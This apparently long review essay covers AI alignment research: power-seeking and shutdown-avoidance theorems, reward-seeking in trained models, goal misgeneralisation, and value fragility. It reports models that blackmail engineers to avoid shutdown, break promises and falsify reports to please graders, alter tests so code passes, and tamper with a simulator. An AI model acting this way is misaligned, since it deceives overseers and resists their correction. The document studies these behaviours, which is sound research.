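Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a result about such goals in a simplified setting. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and a goal gives each state a reward, which is a number for how good it is to be there. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, though later rewards count for less. The argument has four steps:

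1. During training, the agent visits some of the states and settles on an action in each one.
2. Many different goals would make those actions the best ones available. Krakovna and Kramar call these goals the training-compatible goal set.
3. The agent learns one goal from this set at random, with every goal equally likely.
4. Later, the agent reaches a state it never visited in training. One action there shuts it down for good, and the others take it to more unfamiliar states.

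Under these conditions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. The proof uses a theorem from Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Turner calls a decision-making process retargetable if changing its objective can change what it chooses, and shows that this property can make agents tend to seek power even if they don't choose perfectly.

### The proof with three rooms

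Suppose the new state offers a choice between shutdown and three rooms, A, B and C. The agent can stay in a room forever and collect that room's reward at every step, but it collects the shutdown reward only once. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, staying in a room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the room's reward. The agent therefore chooses shutdown only if the shutdown reward is more than 10 times the best room's reward.

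Suppose a goal gives 100 to shutdown and 5, 3 and 1 to rooms A, B and C. The best room is worth 50 in total, so the agent accepts shutdown. If the rewards for shutdown and room A are swapped, room A is worth 1,000 in total and shutdown only 5, so the agent avoids shutdown. It also avoids shutdown if the swap is with room B or C instead.

Every goal that leads the AI to accept shutdown therefore has three partners that lead it to avoid shutdown. No two goals share a partner, because a partner's highest reward is in the room that was swapped, and undoing that swap gives only one original goal. So the AI avoids shutdown under at least three-quarters of the goals. With the numbers 100, 5, 3 and 1, it does so under exactly 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. If the largest number were 40 instead of 100, it would avoid shutdown under all 24.

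With n rooms instead of three, the share that avoids shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), so with 99 rooms it is at least 99%. Real environments may have very many states that an agent could keep returning to. The more the agent cares about the future, the more of these states count, because even a state it can revisit only occasionally becomes worth more than a single reward.

The swaps never take a goal out of the training-compatible set. They change the rewards only of states the agent didn't visit in training, so in the model they don't affect its behavior during training.

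Training therefore has no effect on the agent's attitude to the new shutdown button. Even if training eliminated all but one in a trillion goals, the remaining goals would differ about unfamiliar states as much as the original ones did. Training's likelihood ratio on the question of shutdown is therefore 1.

### How different is the new situation?

Krakovna and Kramar state openly that the result assumes the agent can't reach any training state from the new one. Every state it can reach is therefore unfamiliar, so training has put no limits on how much the agent values those states.

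The swaps also require that the agent couldn't have reached the new states from its training environment. If it could have walked into room A, an agent whose goal gave room A an enormous reward would have done so. Staying put would therefore have ruled out that goal.

The result is much weaker if what the agent learned in training partly carries over to the new situation. Suppose the agent learned to accept shutdown in training, and there is an 80% chance that it treats the new shutdown button the same way. The swapping argument then applies only to the remaining 20%, so the guaranteed minimum chance that it avoids shutdown falls from 75% to 15%. The 80% is invented, but the result depends heavily on the real figure. Finding it would require studying how trained systems generalise, which the theorem doesn't cover.

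Two other assumptions make shutdown less attractive to the agent than it might otherwise be. Rewards can't be negative, which excludes agents that dislike running and would prefer to be off. The agent can also avoid shutdown just by choosing a different action, and nobody tries to stop it. An AI deciding whether to fight its developers for control would have a very different chance of success.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) fairly describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as reasoning about the set of goals compatible with an agent's training, not an observation of trained agents. Earlier theorems assumed that agents act optimally for a goal that training hasn't shaped. Krakovna and Kramar replace this idealisation with another, that agents learn some goal from the compatible set.

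### Turner's objection

Turner now strongly criticises applying such theorems to trained systems, and says he regrets the time he spent on them. He argues that reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and that we have no good reason to expect the network to end up maximising a reward function of its own, let alone one drawn at random from all those that fit its training.

His example is a network that learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. The training-compatible goals include finding cheese, but also standing in the bottom left square of any maze that wasn't in the training set. The vast majority of these goals would not lead the agent to the top right corner or to the cheese in a new maze. But the trained agent tended to go to the top right and look for cheese once it was there, as Turner had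 predicted. This would have been extremely unlikely if its goal had been drawn at random from the training-compatible ones.

Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set can't predict how a network will generalise, but replied that it can still predict power-seeking. She argued that a motive to pursue whatever accompanied reward in training is a kind of training-compatible goal, and that power is useful for many such motives. She added that the model was intended for standard reinforcement learning, not language models. Another participant pointed out that the theorem can apply to a network that doesn't store a reward function, as long as the network acts as if it were maximising one. Turner still considers power-seeking reasonably likely and accepted that it follows from the assumptions, but doesn't think the assumptions are realistic.

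Turner seems to be right about the percentages. The maze agent went to the corner in new mazes because the corner had been rewarding in old ones. Its attitudes to unfamiliar places came from its attitudes to familiar ones, so we can't freely swap its attitudes among the unfamiliar places, and the n/(n + 1) formula doesn't apply. Krakovna's reply relies on the older idea that power helps with most goals. That idea is plausible but far less precise than the theorem, and it gives no particular probability.

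### How much does "power is useful" predict?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney agrees that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But he thinks results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give this claim only limited support.

He also proves that neither power nor any other goal that is useful in this general way can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, an agent may have to choose between more money and better information. Which is better depends on its goals, so we can't predict its choice just from knowing that it has a reason to seek power. Many ordinary decisions could be like this.

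Tarsney expects the prediction to be more reliable when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could do almost anything would rarely have to give up one kind of power to get another. The prediction may therefore be of little use for judging what an AI will do on a normal working day, but more useful for judging what it would do if it could take over, which is the important case for estimating the risk of catastrophe.

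### From coins to graders

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent receives correct feedback in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. The classic example is Langosco and colleagues' coin agent, whose training was compatible with both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of running right. Image classifiers have made similar mistakes. One that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

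In both cases, the system learned something simple that usually coincided with the right answer. Developers can fix this by adding training examples in which the two don't coincide, as the researchers did when they moved the coin. This is much harder when the reward itself is what coincides with the right answer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies this problem in language models. A reward-seeker does whatever it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its output, while an aligned model does what its developers intend. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so more training examples of the same kind can't separate them.

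To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs but OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

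The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so it was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

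Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gained influence during training relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The influence of those three relative to each other changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader gained influence only because later versions absorbed the documents better.

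Good behaviour is much stronger evidence of a good motive when the model expects to lose reward by it. A hypothetical honest model would always keep its promises, whatever it believed the grader rewarded. The late version of o3 keeps its promise 91% of the time when it believes that the grader rewards honesty. The honest model is only about 1.1 times as likely to do so, which makes a kept promise weak evidence of honesty. When o3 believes that the grader rewards finishing the task, it keeps its promise 13% of the time, and the honest model is about 7.7 times as likely to keep its promise.

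The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from one run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong writer vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking that this method can detect, and nobody yet knows which differences between Olmo 3 and the original models explain the different results.

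Rewarding a model for cheating does seem to make its behaviour worse. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. The trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, which suggests that the models had picked up a more general habit of pleasing the grader.

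It is less clear whether reward-seeking is an unacceptable goal. A model that wants approval for its own sake might be harmless as long as someone competent is grading it. Højmark and colleagues worry about what happens when the grader is absent or makes mistakes, and note that such a model might even try to seize control of the reward process. A model that wants approval only as a means to something else is more dangerous, because it has no reason to keep behaving well once its graders can no longer affect what it cares about. The method Højmark and colleagues use doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

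### Does more varied training help?

Varied training is the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation, but it may encourage reward-seeking.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, a habit that works only on that task can be reinforced up to 1,000 times, and so can the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. If the updates come equally from 100 kinds of task, a specialised habit can be reinforced at most 10 times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. The general strategy could therefore overtake the habits even if it was much rarer at the start.

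*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

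Trying to do what the user actually wants is also useful on all 100 kinds of task, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking has an advantage when the grader makes mistakes, as Wentworth argued about human raters. Varied tasks could therefore be much safer with accurate graders than with careless ones.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training favours about equally, all of which aim fairly directly at whatever makes training keep them. It doesn't treat the emergence of such motives as certain. For example, developers can use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed. A well-meaning model can then take the shortcut and earn as much reward as a reward-seeker, so training is less likely to replace it. Højmark and colleagues agree that inoculation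 prompting can help, but note that it can also generalise in undesirable ways.

### Alignment training that carried over

Some training does lead to good behaviour in situations quite unlike the ones it used. Anthropic had found that, in fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text and measured how often it still misbehaved in three tests of this sort.

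| Additional training | Amount of text (in tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of refusals, with good ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of refusals, with good ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

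Thousands of examples of the right action made surprisingly little difference, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding good reasons helped far more. The advice examples were the most efficient, even though they resembled the tests least. In them, a person faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential here too. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

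The model that learned from giving advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitations of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that Anthropic trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call training on imitations of the tests risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

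They think the original misbehaviour came from gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When Claude had to use tools and act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In their experiments, such improvements also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

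This explanation suggests a more realistic version of Krakovna and Kramar's model. Where training doesn't settle what an agent should do, their agent has a random goal, whereas a language model falls back on what it learned from text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They gave models different documents about how to behave, then the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values because the alignment training was compatible with more than one set. The earlier documents, which developers can choose, influenced which set a model adopted.

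OpenAI has had encouraging results with reinforcement learning as well. It rewarded models for showing traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction in realistic situations, and the models improved on many other tests of alignment. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Still, a reward-seeker could score well on all of these tests if it realised what they measured.

But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic remarked in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly. His remark is compatible with the successes above, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training generalised well or poorly in the same model, depending on what they trained it on.

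### Traits that accompany success

Training can make a trait more common if the trait is correlated with reward, even if nobody meant to reward it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are overconfident, and that overconfident answers are rewarded 60% of the time and other answers 40% of the time. If training reinforced only the rewarded answers, the overconfident share would rise to about 27%. This is the odds rule again, with odds of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 1.5. After ten rounds with the same ratio, about 94% of answers would be overconfident.

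*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In a small simulation, the researchers kept the reward function fixed and left the trait out of it. They changed how the trait developed by varying only how common it was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions.

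Developers can also use such calculations to predict what training will do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 318 training runs and finds that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, though some behaviours become much more or less common. The researchers made better predictions when they combined how common a behaviour was at the start with how much the reward function favoured it. They could also use changes to the reward function to predict accurately how far training would suppress misbehaviour.

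Training can push goals strongly towards safety when the grader notices bad behaviour and good behaviour doesn't reduce the model's reward. If the grader overlooks a kind of cheating that helps the model succeed, training makes cheating more common. A willingness to resist shutdown in circumstances that never arise in training has no direct effect on reward, so training would change it only through its links to other traits, such as persistence at difficult tasks, which developers reward because it is useful.

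## How close to human values must a goal be before it is safe to pursue it hard?

Even very good training is unlikely to give an AI exactly the values its developers intend. Developers can more realistically hope for a proxy, a goal that resembles human values by some test but isn't identical to them. Constraints that bring an AI's goals closer to ours could remove most of the risk if small errors do only small harm. But if almost any error is fatal once a powerful AI acts on it, these constraints barely lower the risk until the goals are nearly perfect.

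### One missing value

The best-known argument that small errors can be fatal is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, from January 2009. Yudkowsky claims that unless the future inherits human morals reliably and in detail, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". The essay describes minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time.
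- A mind that values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, spends eternity in a pleasant delusion.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that most intelligent agents would explore only as long as they were likely to find something better, and would then stick to the best option they had found, without getting bored. People enjoy novelty for its own sake because of how we happened to evolve.

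Yudkowsky claims only that more than one kind of error is fatal, not that every error is. The examples also all leave out a whole value. The AI researcher Katja Grace, whose objection Carlsmith cites, pointed out that this is a rather special way of being slightly wrong. People make this kind of mistake when they list everything that matters and forget an item. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a neural network trained on a huge number of photographs will rarely leave them out. It makes different kinds of errors, which Grace guessed would usually do much less damage.

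Grace also questioned the assumption that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its errors faster than its influence grows. The formal results on fragility mostly concern the harsher case where nobody corrects the AI once it is running.

### Close by what measure?

One reply to Grace is that "slightly wrong" means little until someone says how to measure the distance between two goals. "Make as many people happy as possible" and "make as many people look happy as possible" differ by a couple of words and often lead to the same actions in ordinary life. But an AI that could paralyse everyone's face into a smile would act very differently depending on which goal it had. Two goals can also have no words in common and be exactly the same, if one is written in English and the other in Chinese.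 Distances in an AI's own representation of the world could differ from both of these measures, so two goals that seem nearly identical to us might be far apart for the AI.

By one measure, a near miss is provably safe. Let f(x) be how good a state of the world x is for people, and g(x) how good it is according to the AI's goal, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that f and g never differ by more than e, in any state at all. Call the state that people would choose p, and the state that the AI would choose a. Then:

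f(a) ≥ g(a) − e, because f and g never differ by more than e

g(a) ≥ g(p), because the AI chose a when it could have chosen p

g(p) ≥ f(p) − e, because f and g never differ by more than e

Together these give f(a) ≥ f(p) − 2e. If the best state for people scores 0.9 and e is 0.05, the AI's choice scores at least 0.8. This bound holds however powerful the AI is and however many parts human values have. The comparison with dialling a phone number doesn't contradict it, because one wrong digit connects the caller to a complete stranger, which is a large error by this measure.

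The bound is less reassuring if the scale covers a very wide range of outcomes. Suppose a score of 1 means a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies. Everyone alive today might then account for far less than 0.1 of the scale, so a loss of 0.1 could include the loss of all of us. And if e limits the error in the reward for each day instead of for the whole future, the AI can lose up to 2e every day.

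The biggest problem is the phrase "in any state at all". Developers can compare an AI's goal with human values in only a sample of the possible states of the world, and a goal that matches those values in almost every state can still differ from them enormously in another.

### The railway junction

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine what happens when a powerful AI has such a goal. They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a goal, an amount of optimising power and a starting probability for each state of the world, and gives new probabilities. It has to meet four conditions:

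- With no power, the probabilities stay the same.
- More power never lowers the expected value of the goal.
- As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that the goal ranks close to the top.
- As power grows without limit, the expected value of the goal approaches its maximum.

Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic if pursuing it with ever more power pushes the expected value for people down to the worst level possible. The definition is demanding because this must happen for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities. They also define partial catastrophes, in which the expected value ends up at or below some chosen level.

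Their example is an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, where two trains are approaching.

| What the trains do | Value for people | Value according to the AI's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI's goal matches human values in three states out of four, but with enough power the AI will crash the trains.

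How much power is enough? One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kv), where k is the optimising power, v is the state's value according to the goal and e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a crash has a one-in-a-million chance at the start and that the other three states are equally likely. These starting chances are invented, but they give a useful picture:

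| Optimising power (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected value for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 150 | 91% | 0.08 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.0006 |

At a power of 50, the AI is much better for people than leaving the switches to chance, even though its goal ranks crashes above every other outcome. Crashes are so unlikely to begin with that the AI's main effect is to send both trains straight on. Testing it at this level would produce about one crash in 2,200 runs. At a power of 150, it crashes the trains nine times out of ten. The same goal could therefore be acceptable in a weak system and catastrophic in a strong one.

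Cross and colleagues then ask how strict a test has to be if training guarantees that the AI's goal matches human values in all but a small share of states. If people don't rate any state as a perfect 1, a test that allows disagreement in even one state will let through a catastrophic goal. A junction with 20 switches has about a million possible settings, so the test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million, or one in a trillion with 40 switches.

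A looser test is enough if people think that many states are perfect. Suppose people score 10% of states at 1. The disaster can't score above 1 under the AI's goal, so it can't beat any perfect state that also scores 1 under that goal. A catastrophic goal would therefore have to differ from people's scores on every perfect state as well as the disaster, which together make up more than 10% of states. As long as people give at least three different scores, a test that allows disagreement on no more than 10% of states rules out every such goal.

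This protection comes from the ceiling on the scale. An AI that could score a crash at 2 would prefer it to any perfect state, which scores only 1. Carlsmith raises the related possibility of giving an AI values that saturate, so that beyond some point more of a good thing adds almost nothing. But a ceiling doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If a perfect state and a disaster both score 1 under the AI's goal, the AI has no reason to prefer either, and some optimisers would choose the disaster.

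### A spike in the wrong place

The world doesn't consist of a short list of states, and a sensible test would tolerate small differences. Cross and colleagues therefore also treat the world as a continuous space with any number of dimensions, each running from 0 to 1. An AI passes their test if its goal is unlikely to differ from human values by more than a small tolerance in a randomly chosen state. They prove that however small the tolerance and however low the permitted failure rate, some catastrophic goal will pass. The proof shows how to build one:

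1. Copy human values, but trim the scale slightly so that no state scores quite 0 or 1.
2. Find the worst state for people and add a narrow spike there that reaches 1.
3. Add a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else, because the model requires every goal to use the whole scale.
4. Make the spike and the dip so narrow that a random test will almost never land in either.

The AI now ranks the state that is worst for people above all others, and a powerful enough AI will try to bring it about. If the spike and the dip together take up 0.02% of the world, 1,000 random tests will miss both about 82% of the time.

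One could object that real goals probably don't have such narrow spikes, but smoother goals help much only when the world can vary in just a few ways. If we limit how quickly values can change from one state to the next, the spike has to be wider, and tests are more likely to find it. Suppose the world has one dimension, and neither human values nor the AI's goal can change by more than 0.2 when the state moves by 0.1. The gap between them can then shrink by at most 0.4 over that distance. If the gap is 1 at the disaster, it stays above 0.1 for a distance of at least 0.225, or more than a fifth of the world, so a random test would probably find it within a few tries. In 20 dimensions, however, a ball with that radius takes up only about 3 × 10^-15 of the world, so random tests are very unlikely to find it.

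All of this shows that catastrophic goals exist but, as Cross and colleagues make clear, not how likely training is to produce one. They call the goal in their proof "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability would require a prior over goals, and a simplicity prior could give almost any answer, depending on the choice of programming language. The theorem shows that passing this kind of test can't guarantee safety, but passing could still be extremely strong evidence that a goal is acceptable.

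Training is unlikely to produce a goal that matches ours in every case except one arbitrary disaster, which it values highly, but not all errors are arbitrary. Wentworth feared that a model might learn to seek its raters' approval. Such a model may place a high value on states in which the raters are badly wrong about what is happening. Some of those states could be disasters, and a powerful AI might be able to bring them about on purpose.

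Carlsmith considers a more general reason to expect near misses to go wrong, called extremal Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the extreme version, the AI's goal correlates with human values in familiar situations, but an AI that optimises very hard searches a vastly larger range, where the correlation fails. The state that scores highest on the AI's goal may then be no better for people than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little. Carlsmith calls this the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen, but adds that it still lacks an explanation of when and why the correlation fails.

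The answer depends on what kind of errors the goal contains. Suppose an AI chooses from a million options whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate of each option's value includes an independent error drawn from the same bell curve. The best option is worth about 4.9, and the one the AI rates highest is worth about 3.4 on average, so the errors reduce the value by only about 30%. Now suppose the AI also overrates one random option by 20. It will choose that option, which is worth 0 on average. This single error does far more damage than the million ordinary ones, but it would barely change the result of a test of the AI's average accuracy.

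### The right values at the wrong exchange rate

In Yudkowsky's examples, the AI's goal leaves out a human value entirely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI's goal covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the AI can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another.

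One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each has a score, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, because those are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls. When diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7 each and the total is about 14, which is worse than at the start.

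Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute that people value but its goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could give up a little more of that attribute in exchange for something in its goal. The damage depends on how low the omitted attributes can go and whether gains in other attributes can make up for the losses. Roughly, if no gain in one attribute can make up for an unlimited fall in another, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough, pursuing any incomplete goal will eventually push the total value to people below any given level. They also show that, at least in theory, people can still benefit if they update the AI's goal regularly as the situation changes.

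This result doesn't cover every goal that is close to human values. Cross and colleagues report that Neth, who reviewed the work in 2026, found it insightful but thought it considered too few kinds of proxy. A goal might include every attribute that people care about and still be simpler than human values. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about everything people value, so they may be more likely to make this error than to leave out an attribute such as boredom.

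Cross and colleagues' third result covers goals under which the AI cares about all the same attributes as people and always prefers more of each, but may trade them off at different rates. Such an AI ends up in an efficient state, where improving one attribute would mean worsening another. There are usually many efficient states, and each is the best one according to some goal of this kind. A partly catastrophic goal therefore exists exactly when at least one of these states is bad enough for people.

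They illustrate this with an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With a fixed budget, it can make a few excellent meals or many cheap ones. An AI that gives too much weight to the number of meals might sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though it cares about satisfaction.

How much people lose depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. Suppose people value 2a + b, where a and b are two attributes, and the AI gets the weights backwards and maximises a + 2b. If a² + b² can't be more than 1, the best result for people is about 2.24 and the AI's choice gives them about 1.79, or 80% of it. If a + b can't be more than 1, the AI puts everything into b, and people get 1 instead of 2. An error in the weights does less harm when each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more and more of the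 other. The outcome can be the worst one possible only if an efficient state is the worst state of all, which Cross and colleagues say is possible but not very natural.

People disagree about exchange rates too. Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering. The two groups are very similar, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would also be content with repeating the best experience forever, or with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, pursuing these friends' values would destroy nearly everything worth having.

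If extremal Goodhart applied to every small difference in values, almost everyone would be as dangerous to everyone else as a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme version of fragility, but it isn't decisive, because nobody has ever had enough power to test his view, and because people might come to agree on reflection in a way that AI systems would not.

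### How many bits does a safe goal need?

Another way to measure closeness is by how much information about human preferences a goal contains. Marklund and colleagues take this approach for what they call consequentialist objectives, which judge an AI only by the outcomes it produces, unlike objectives that train an AI to imitate people's actions. In their example, an AI maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could easily have forbidden either trick if they had thought of it, but there are far too many possible tricks to list.

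Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected result below some threshold between two baselines. The first, the contemporary value, is the best result we can expect from behaviour chosen with no information about the world or about people's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, the primordial value, is the best result we can expect from an AI that knows the world very well but maximises a goal chosen with no information about people's preferences. A superintelligent robot whose goal was to make its camera record some random pattern might rearrange the whole world to do it. In this model, the danger comes entirely from competence. Because the threshold can be close to the contemporary value, a "catastrophe" may be only slightly worse than the result of an AI that does nothing.

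With these baselines, their lower bound on the information in a safe goal can be written exactly:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome, taking whichever outcome has the highest chance. D measures how far the safety threshold, t, is above the primordial level, b, which is the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation:

D = t × log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b))

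If t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe goal then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is about as much as the text of a novel. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least half a terabyte.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. They say that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one completely. In a simple case they work through, the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the share of outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that is about 10 bits. The number reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, and much of the disagreement over whether value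 is fragile is about how rare they are.

The bound also depends heavily on the assumption that values are independent. It is only a minimum, so a goal could contain more bits than the bound requires and still be unsafe. The result is still a useful warning about fixed goals. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want while it works, so that its designers don't have to supply all the information in advance. They also point out that current systems, whose parameters developers freeze after training, don't explicitly optimise a goal about outcomes, though some might act as if they did.

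### A little optimisation

Limiting how hard the AI optimises is another way to make an imperfect goal safer. Later in their paper, Marklund and colleagues consider an AI that is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed behaviour. The optimisation pressure sets how much weight the goal has relative to this penalty. With no pressure, the AI keeps to the uninformed behaviour and gets the contemporary value.

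A theorem called Goldilocks' law states that, however few bits about human preferences a goal may contain, some goal within that limit will do better than the contemporary value at some level of pressure above zero. The theorem requires only that the number of possible behaviours and outcomes is finite, and that the best uninformed behaviours sometimes differ in how well they really turn out.

The proof uses a goal that can be almost entirely random noise, with a tiny amount of true human value mixed in. When the pressure rises very slightly from zero, the noise cancels out on average but the true value doesn't, so the AI becomes slightly more likely to choose behaviours that are really better. As the pressure keeps rising, the AI starts to search for states where the noise happens to be high.

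Marklund and colleagues conclude that the right limit on capabilities "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only that the result will be better than the contemporary value, perhaps by a minute amount. It shows that some suitable goal exists, not that developers will end up with one, and it doesn't specify how much pressure is safe. In the railway example, the safe level depended on the starting chance of a crash, and an operator who saw excellent results at a power of 50 would have had no obvious reason to stop there.

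Developers already limit optimisation in rough ways. During reinforcement learning, they often penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version, or stop training early.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a design that limits optimisation more precisely. As Cross and colleagues describe it, a quantilizer picks an action from the top share q of actions instead of taking the very best one. It works like this:

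1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if the AI weren't optimising. It could describe what a human would do, for example.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the AI's goal.
3. Keep the top share q of the base distribution, such as the top 1%.
4. Choose at random from what is left, in proportion to the base probabilities.

A quantilizer can limit expected harm even when nobody knows what the harm is. When it discards all but a share q of the base distribution's probability, the probability of each remaining action rises by a factor of at most 1/q. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm of its choice is therefore at most 1/q times that of choosing from the base distribution. With q at 1%, a quantilizer is at most 100 times as harmful on average as whoever it imitates.

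In the railway example, the base chance of a crash was one in a million. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% would crash the trains one time in 10,000, and the expected value for people would be about 0.90, almost the best possible. If it used only the top one-millionth, it would always choose the crash.

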